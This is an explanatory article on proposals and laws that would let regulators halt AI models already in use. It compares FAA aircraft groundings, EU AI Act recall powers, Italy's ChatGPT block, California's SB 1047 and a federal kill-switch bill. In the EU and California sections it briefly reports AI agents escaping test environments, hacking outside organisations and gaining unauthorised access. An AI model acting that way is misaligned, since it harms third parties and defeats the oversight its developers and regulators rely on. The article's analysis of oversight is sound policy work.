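# Proposals to Let Regulators Halt AI Models Already in Use

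## Aircraft grounding and the proposals for an AI agency like the FAA

An aviation regulator's grounding order requires all aircraft of a type to stop flying until stated conditions are met. The best-known recent case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded for 20 months after two crashes. Since 2023, company heads, senators and researchers have proposed giving a public authority a similar power over artificial intelligence. This power to order a halt would let the authority legally require a company to stop offering or running an AI model. An AI Kill Switch Act is now before Congress, and in June 2026 a US government order took offline two models belonging to Anthropic, a leading AI developer.

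A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights and users reach the model through the provider's servers, so the provider can cut off access. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot get the copies back. Most developers build in safeguards so that their models refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past those safeguards.

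### How the FAA grounds aircraft

The FAA can ground aircraft because they need its permission to fly. A new airliner design needs a type certificate, which the agency issues once it finds that the design meets its safety standards. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. Congress set both requirements in 49 U.S.C. 44704, and the detailed rules are in 14 CFR part 21. Under 49 U.S.C. 44709, the agency can later amend, suspend or revoke a certificate. In June 1979, for example, it suspended the type certificate of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 after a crash in Chicago killed 273 people.

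Most faults call for a milder response than grounding. The FAA's usual tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding rule under 14 CFR part 39 that requires operators to inspect, repair or limit the use of a product. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and thinks the same condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. In a typical case, the FAA (2019) adopted a directive for certain older Boeing 737s after a report of wrongly made slat tracks, the rails that carry the movable panels at the front of the wing. Airlines had to search their maintenance records and inspect any parts from suspect lots. The agency invited comments only after adopting the rule.

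If the FAA Administrator determines that an air safety emergency needs immediate action, 49 U.S.C. 46105(c) allows an order that takes effect at once, without a prior hearing. The agency must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, with 189 people on board. Attention soon turned to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. The agency warned that a faulty reading from one sensor could lead MCAS to force the aircraft into a dive, according to the aviation news service AIN (2019). The directive gave pilots a procedure for that situation, and the MAX stayed in service.

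On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The next day the FAA told foreign regulators, in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), that it had sent staff to support the investigation, but it did not ground the aircraft. According to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019), the agency kept saying the MAX was safe while regulators from dozens of countries, including Canada and the European Union, grounded their fleets. AIN reported that by 13 March even Boeing was recommending a suspension of the global fleet, while saying it had "full confidence" in the aircraft. The FAA issued its grounding order that day.

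The FAA published the order in full as *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). It clearly answers six questions that also apply to every later case involving an AI model.

1. Who may order a halt? The head of the FAA, a standing agency with its own engineers, under powers that Congress had written down long before anyone designed the MAX.

2. What triggers it? A determination that an emergency exists in air safety. Nobody need have died: the FAA's previous grounding of a new type, the Boeing 787 in 2013, followed a series of battery fires without fatalities.

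3. What evidence does the authority need? Less than one might expect. The FAA cited new information from the Ethiopian wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after takeoff, together with refined satellite tracking of its flight path. These showed "some similarities" with the Lion Air crash, enough to warrant investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". Neither investigation had finished.

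4. How far and how fast does the order reach? It bound US airlines everywhere, and everyone in US territory, from the moment of issue. Aircraft already in the air could complete their soonest planned landing and then not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers, for storage, testing or repair. An airline that disobeyed risked its operating certificate, and small businesses and individuals risked a civil penalty of up to $13,333 per flight.

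5. Who reviews it? A federal court of appeals. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to file a petition.

6. How does the product return to use? Through a repair that the regulator has approved. The FAA concluded that the crashes had a common cause, proposed an airworthiness directive in August 2020, took public comments, approved an amended design on 17 November and issued the final directive the next day. Its notice lifting the ban, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), did not simply set the old fleet free. Existing US aircraft needed the corrective work, which included new flight-control software, before they could fly again, and airlines had to complete new pilot training and maintenance.

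The FAA grounded every MAX in the country on a suspicion, but allowed them to fly again only after a diagnosis and a redesign. The case also shows that legal power alone does not ensure that a regulator will act promptly. The FAA already had this authority before the first crash, but used it only after most of its peers had acted and the manufacturer had asked it to.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

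The idea of a comparable agency for AI reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would make, Altman did not name the FAA, but he proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could "take that license away". He also proposed safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent audits. A revocable licence goes further than approval before release, but Altman did not say what would happen to a model that millions of people were already using if its developer lost the licence.

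Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, proposed something closer to grounding. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of new medicines. He also wanted an agency to monitor models after release, with "authority to call things back".

In September 2023 two members of the same subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework for legislation. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To be licensed, they would have to maintain risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. The framework mainly governs who can get a licence. A conditional licence implies that the body could withdraw it, but the senators did not describe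 a procedure for stopping a model in use, and they did not base their proposal on the FAA.

The fullest argument from 2023 is *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They identify three difficulties with the most capable models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities spread quickly after release. They recommend processes for setting standards, requirements to register and report, and means of enforcement, which might include licences to deploy or even develop a model. They cite air travel as a precedent for licensing, along with power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, but don't model their proposal on the FAA. Developers would have to keep monitoring a deployed model and repeat the risk assessment when they learned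 something new about it. But the paper focuses mostly on what happens before deployment. For open-weight models there is little alternative, because once the weights have spread, regulators may be unable to halt the model.

### Amodei's proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "we should model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration". He argued that the most capable models, like airplanes, should undergo technical testing and auditing, and that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they fall short of high safety standards.

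Amodei's detailed proposals are narrower. They would require testing for models above a threshold of computing power, in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing. The government could then "block or deter deployment" of a model with unacceptable risks in those areas, subject to protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. These proposals do not repeat the word "reversed". Amodei does not specify how an agency would withdraw a model already in use, how much notice it would give, or whose evidence it would rely on.

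Even so, this was a much stronger power than the one OpenAI had proposed eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, writes that Anthropic's plan lets the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block deployment.

In October, the news outlet Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block only those models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The crash of one full airliner would meet that threshold. The difficulty with AI is showing that the threat is real before the damage happens.

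In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, while still calling a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". Under the second, on testing, government should be able to block commercial releases and also "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). An agency could therefore stop a model before any customer had used it. Under the fifth, a qualified agency would block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, concludes that the two principles together come close to a licence to train.

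The passage Stanton quotes does not mention the FAA or reversing a release. Between June and November, the emphasis moved from models already on the market to those still in the laboratory. That makes sense if the worst dangers arise during development, but it makes the proposal less like grounding, which applies to aircraft already carrying passengers.

### How far the analogy holds

In one respect grounding suits AI models better than aircraft. The FAA grounds a whole type because a design flaw in one aircraft probably exists in its siblings. Copies of an AI model are identical down to the last number, so a jailbreak that works on one copy should work on every other copy with the same safeguards. And a provider can stop a hosted model within minutes, without having to get anything safely to the ground first. (Its customers may be another matter, if they have built hospitals' or banks' systems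 on top of it.)

The first problem with an AI agency like the FAA is that AI has no equivalent of aviation's safety standards. The FAA judges a large airliner against 14 CFR part 25 and decades of accompanying guidance, under which a failure that would destroy the aircraft should be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers who disagree about whether a system meets that figure still agree on what it means. An AI developer can report how often a model gave useful help in a test on biological weapons, but nobody can say with authority what rate would be safe or how well the test predicts what a determined user might achieve.

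Modern airliners suffer fewer than one fatal accident per million flights, so two crashes of a new type within five months stood out immediately, and investigators had wreckage and flight data to compare. An AI regulator would mostly have to act on evidence of what a model could do in the wrong hands, which a company could dispute in good faith. Amodei's main evidence in June was of this kind. He said the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview showed that the most advanced models pose real risks to cybersecurity. The FAA was slow to act in March 2019 even after 346 people had died, and an agency with only test results would have a harder time defending a halt.

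Aircraft are also few, large and individually registered. This is roughly true of the data centres that run hosted models, but not of the copies of an open-weight model. If a regulator ordered the developer of such a model to halt it, the developer could take down the official download page and stop running the model itself, but copies that other people had saved would keep working. An order against everyone who holds a copy would be very difficult to enforce.

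The comparison may be weakest on the return to service. The FAA could lift its ban in 2020 because engineers had found the cause of the crashes and could show that new software removed it. An AI developer can block a particular jailbreak but cannot show that no others exist. An agency that required such proof would keep the model offline forever, while accepting a patch for the known jailbreak would mean requiring far less than the FAA did.

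### Objections and replies

Critics of an FAA for AI object most strongly to the first of these gaps: without an agreed test of safety, a licensing agency has no standard to apply. Amodei concedes much of this. He recalls that Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules showed how a fixed list of requirements can go wrong, with unimportant matters taking up 95% of the compliance effort while serious risks were missing from the list. For that reason he supported only transparency rules in 2025. He argues that the risks have since become definite enough to test for, at least in his four areas, and that authorised private evaluators could compete to develop better methods. The Institute for Security and Technology is less optimistic, at least about OpenAI's version, and finds that most of what that regime would need in order to work "has yet to be built", including the definitions of its thresholds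 and the institutions that would do the assessing. Aviation built up its standards over decades of accidents, and it is an open question whether AI would allow that kind of learning.

A second worry is delay, with drug approval as the usual example. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he complains that AI-designed medicines will overload the system. He wants the FDA to move faster on those medicines but wants stricter rules for the AI models that help design them. The two positions are compatible, since a dangerous model could do harm on a scale that a bad drug could not, but it is fair to ask why an AI agency would avoid the delays he describes at the FDA. The objection also applies much more to requiring approval before release than to a power to halt, because an agency that could only stop models after release would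 not delay any launch. The FDA has both powers. Under 21 U.S.C. 355(e), the health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if there is an imminent hazard to public health, and the company gets an expedited hearing afterwards. That is close to the FAA's emergency order, and the 2023 proposals would have lost little by copying it.

The most bitter dispute is over who gains. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that large companies want rules that they can afford but new rivals cannot. Sacks had been making a broader case since September, when Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported his suggestion that an Anthropic researcher's public resignation was "orchestrated". Outside the administration, Political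 Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the possibility that the companies simply wanted to cement their position and block new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation and thinks the present race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

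The history of aviation partly supports the critics. In 2020, a US House committee that investigated the 737 MAX blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy, but also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Private evaluators who depend on AI companies for their fees could also become too lenient.

Proponents have partial answers to this charge. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. Amodei's threshold of computing power would exempt small developers unless they trained very large models. In his November text, he also argues that federal law should be mostly a floor that leaves states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A firm seeking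 federal rules to shield itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both. These positions make the crude version of the charge hard to sustain, though a costly testing regime could still favour the largest companies whatever their motives.

The capture argument, like the one about delay, applies mainly to approval before release. An order to halt a model in use falls hardest on the company with the most users. The danger with such an order is that a government could use it against a company it dislikes. In his November principle, Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The FAA's March 2019 order had most of what such a process would require: a published statement of reasons, the statute it rested on, a condition for lifting it and a court to appeal to.

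## The EU AI Act's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already allows public authorities to halt an AI product. It takes much of its approach from product safety law and shares some terms with the rules for toys and machinery. A withdrawal stops a product that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall means retrieving, disabling or taking out of service a product that users already have. For a hosted model the two are almost the same, because a provider that cuts off access shuts out new and existing users together.

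The Act treats AI systems and general-purpose models separately. A model becomes part of a system when a company adds an interface and other components, so ChatGPT is a system that contains a GPT model. National authorities supervise most systems and can order a recall. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office and can only "request" a recall.

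### AI systems

Each member state has at least one market surveillance authority, a body that checks products on the market and can act against dangerous or non-compliant ones. Under *Article 79* of the Act, this authority must evaluate an AI system once it has "sufficient reason" to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within a period that the authority sets, up to a maximum of 15 working days.

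If the company does not take adequate action in time, the authority must take provisional measures to ban or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified and authorities elsewhere must take suitable action in their own markets. If one objects, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide whether the measure was justified. Either every member state then follows it or the first one has to lift it. For systems that break one of the Act's outright prohibitions, the deadlines are 30 and 60 days instead. The first country's ban applies in the meantime, so these periods delay only its extension to other countries.

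A company cannot avoid these powers by labelling its own system low-risk, because Article 80 lets the authority check that classification and, if it is wrong, require the company to follow the stricter rules.

Article 82 covers high-risk AI systems that meet every requirement of the Act but are still dangerous. Such a system might screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The authority can require the company to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk by a set date, and the Commission reviews whether the demand was justified. Article 82 does not name withdrawal or recall, but if the system cannot be fixed, taking it out of use may be the only appropriate measure.

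The procedure can move faster than these periods suggest. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation normally gives a company at least 10 working days to be heard before an authority acts, but in urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. After a report of a serious incident involving a high-risk system, Article 73 gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures.

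Until the end of 2027, though, these powers will apply to few systems, mostly prohibited ones and those that breach transparency duties. A recital to the Act, reproduced on the legal-text site Springlex, limits the Article 79 procedure to those two groups and high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the duties for high-risk systems. According to euaiact.com's guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties now start in December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, a delay of 16 months, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

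The Omnibus also prohibited systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider can break this rule unintentionally if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it, including against people who try to get around them. Of the rules for systems, this one comes closest to allowing a halt because of a jailbreak.

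A second change moved supervision of the best-known chatbots from national authorities to the AI Office. Under the amended Article 75, the Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The new Article 75a, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the Office to look into it, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Before banning or recalling such a system, the Office must notify the authority in each market affected.

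### General-purpose models

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable ones. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or if the Commission designates it because of a comparable impact. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

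An intervention can begin when the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The European Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can act without one. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and allows the Commission to ask for the model weights and for access to the servers that run the model. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were testing.

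Article 93 contains the power to halt a model. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Before making a request, it may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

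The thresholds in Article 93 are the wrong way round. The Commission can request measures that reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a recall whenever it considers one necessary and appropriate. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately and it would struggle to justify a recall without similarly strong evidence.

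### Whether a request is an order

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes Article 93 as a power to "require" action, and the fines for non-compliance support that reading. Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

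But a provider willing to risk the fine could keep its model running for some time. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, also on X, two years later. It is also unclear whether the Commission could charge a defiant AI provider by the day. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, but it grants only the power to impose fines.

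The Commission has given itself a stronger power for emergencies. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets it "order interim measures", including keeping a model off the market, before it opens fining proceedings. The Commission can use this power only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. The power has been in force since August 2026 and is the closest equivalent in EU law to the FAA's emergency order. The article sets no minimum notice period, but it also sets no expiry date for measures and no conditions for lifting them.

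It is unclear whether the power would survive in court. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the draft, arguing that the AI Act allows interim measures only against AI systems and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements. It asked the Commission to delete the provision, or at least to give providers a hearing and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the provision without adding either safeguard.

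The objection is serious because the implementing regulation rests on two clauses of the Act, which cover the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines, and neither mentions halting a model. Article 93 already lets the Commission request a withdrawal, and the Commission could reply that an interim measure only brings this forward, but that would not explain why the measure is an order rather than a request. Article 101's list of punishable conduct does not mention interim measures either, so if a provider disobeyed one, the Commission might have to fine it for the underlying violation instead. The complaint about hearings is weaker because Article 94 already gives model providers the 2019 regulation's right to be heard, along with its exception for urgent cases.

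A provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Act does not say how to contest a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the EU treaties, a company has two months to challenge a Commission act that is legally binding on it, and a court would probably treat a request backed by a fine of billions as binding. The challenge would not automatically suspend the request, but the provider could ask the court to suspend it.

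### A hosted model that helps with cyberattacks

Suppose researchers find in early 2027 that a hosted model with systemic risk gives serious help to people attacking hospital networks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists "cyber offence" among the risks that providers of such models must address, so the case falls within the AI Office's remit. The scientific panel could alert the Office, or the Office could take up the case on its own initiative.

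Enforcement would most likely begin with a call to the provider. In its enforcement guidance, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. A cooperative provider could tighten its safeguards or cut off access the same day, before the Commission had used any of those powers.

If the provider disputed the danger, the Commission could adopt an interim measure. The researchers' results might support a prima facie finding that the provider had failed to reduce a systemic risk. In theory this could take a few days, but the Commission would have to check the results, draft a decision that could withstand a challenge and get it approved. Christoph describes the unit responsible for these models as small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for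 this work by 2030.

Without a finding of urgency, the case would take months. The Office would request information, evaluate the model and normally give the provider at least 10 working days to comment before requesting a withdrawal. If the provider refused, the fining procedure would follow.

The Commission might also find it hard to show the violation required for an interim measure against an older model. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), models on the market before the rules took effect in August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

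The AI Office has its strongest powers over the chatbot built on the model, where it can issue orders. But the danger of a chatbot helping with hacking is covered mainly by the rules for the model. A general chatbot that gives such help is not usually a high-risk system, does not necessarily break any of the prohibitions, and may meet every transparency duty.

Even a successful halt would cover only the EU market. The provider could block European users and keep serving everyone else, including attackers abroad who target European hospitals. The FAA's grounding order of March 2019 did not bind foreign airlines abroad either, but it protected people in the United States from crashes there by keeping the aircraft from flying in the country. Withdrawing a model from the EU does much less to protect people in the EU.

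### The Commission's powers in use

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

When a journalist asked on 11 September about OpenAI agents that had got out of control, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). His statement is blunter than Article 93, under which the Commission asks the provider to take these steps.

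In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

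Lawyers quickly questioned whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In its 2025 guidance, the Commission argues that some duties start earlier, because the Act explicitly requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development. If the exemption covers these incidents, the Commission has no power to halt a model that is still in the laboratory, the stage at which Amodei's November proposals would have a regulator step in.

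By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly requested or ordered a halt to any model.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A European authority used privacy law to halt a leading chatbot well before the AI Act took effect. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT without processing its users' data, so it blocked access from Italy.

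The immediate trigger was a data breach ten days earlier, which had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. The Garante had not tested what the model could do and did not need to, since most of these failings were visible from outside the company.

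Less than two weeks later, the Garante published its terms for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had until 30 April to publish a clear privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users to confirm their age. It had until the end of September to introduce a proper age verification system. OpenAI made enough of the changes for ChatGPT to return on 28 April, four weeks after the block began, but the Garante continued its investigation.

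The terms worked because a company could meet them within a month and a regulator could check that it had. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would find it much harder to write terms like these.

The AI Act leaves this route open because, under Article 2, it does not affect the GDPR. In January 2025 the Garante took similar action against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The Garante would have less freedom to act against OpenAI now that an Irish subsidiary is responsible for the company's European users' data. Ireland's data protection authority therefore takes the lead, and the Garante could act alone only in urgent cases and for at most three months, which would still be long enough for a block like the one in 2023.

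## California's SB 1047 and the federal AI Kill Switch Act

Italy could stop ChatGPT in 2023 because OpenAI was able to block a whole country at short notice. Two American bills were written to require that kind of ability by law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers build a shutdown capability, the technical means to stop a model they run, but no agency could have ordered a shutdown. The federal AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would add the power to order one.

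### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, and both houses passed it in late August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative that a developer controls. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and lightly retrained copies.

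SB 1047 defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. This computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Anyone who retrained a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, and the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

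Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly". It also had to write a safety protocol detailing the conditions under which it would do so, publish the protocol with redactions, and follow it as written. The bill did not prescribe those conditions, but it required a developer carrying out a shutdown to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This caution is sensible if power companies have come to rely on the model, but the developer could decide how much weight to give the risk.

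Operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second had a matching duty. At full theoretical speed, a cluster that size could train a covered model in under 12 days. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down everything that customer was using to train or run models. A cloud company could therefore have stopped a model even if its developer refused to.

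### Why no agency could have ordered a shutdown

SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations such as the updated thresholds, but the board would have had no power over any particular model. Developers would have reported safety incidents to California's Attorney General within 72 hours. The Attorney General could not have ordered a shutdown either, and would have had to sue the developer and ask a court for an injunction to stop a model.

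Such a suit had two promising grounds. First, the bill prohibited developers from offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Second, the bill required developers to follow their own protocols, so a company would have broken the law if it kept a model running after its published conditions for a shutdown were met. The second ground would have been much easier to prove, but it gave developers a reason to write vague conditions.

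Under SB 1047, the state would have had to persuade a judge before it could shut down a model, whereas the FAA can ground a fleet at once and an airline that objects must go to court. The difference in speed might have been small in a clear emergency, because a California court can issue a temporary restraining order within days. In a doubtful case, the model would have stayed online while the state made its argument. But the requirement would also have prevented a governor with a grudge against a company from shutting down its model without a judge's approval.

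SB 1047's fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have been modest. A developer would have paid up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first fine would have been at most $10 million.

### Open-weight models

The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. An off switch built into the download would not help, since whoever runs the weights chooses the software and can leave the switch out.

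Opponents still argued that the bill would devastate open-source AI. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared someone might later delete it. Wiener replied that the duty did not apply to copies outside the developer's control, and he had amended the bill to make this clear. Fortune (2024) quoted him that month calling the bill "a reasonable, light-touch bill".

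The bill's text supports Wiener on the shutdown duty, but his reply does not answer the whole objection, because the bill's duty of reasonable care was broader. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that a model's derivatives did not cause critical harm, even derivatives they no longer controlled. A company that published its weights could therefore have been sued over a lightly modified copy that it could not stop. Supporters could fairly answer that this is a reason to be careful before publishing weights, but the critics were still right that the bill would have made open-weight releases riskier for developers.

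### The veto and what followed

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than their risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

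Newsom's veto message does not mention the shutdown duty. His argument about thresholds bears on which developers should need a shutdown capability, but he gave no reason to exempt the largest ones.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which left out the shutdown duty, the duties on computing clusters and the compulsory audits. The law requires developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents, two requirements that Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) described when the bill was still before the legislature. Large developers must also explain how they would respond to such an incident. Their plans might include shutting down the model, but the law does not require this.

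In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked several companies, Newsom changed his mind. He asked two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how California could require a kill switch, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), adds that an independent organisation would keep checking that the switch worked. SB 1047 had provided for annual compliance audits, but not for continuous checks of the switch. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) pointed out that the order did not yet require anyone to build a kill switch. On 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators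 introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

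The revenue test may exempt some of the most important systems. If it applies to each system separately, a new model would fall outside the law at launch because it earned nothing the year before. If it applies to all of a company's large systems together, the law would cover the leading developers from the first day. The text allows either reading, and the department would have to settle the question in its rules.

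The AI Kill Switch Act largely leaves open-weight developers alone, because publishing weights for download does not clearly count as offering a hosted service. Rep. Ted Lieu has presented the bill mainly as a response to closed models. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office, he argues that "advanced closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies.

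Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. The department would also have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", with measures that match the severity and urgency of the risk. A company might slow the system, disable one capability, suspend the system, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The milder measures resemble the FAA's airworthiness directives.

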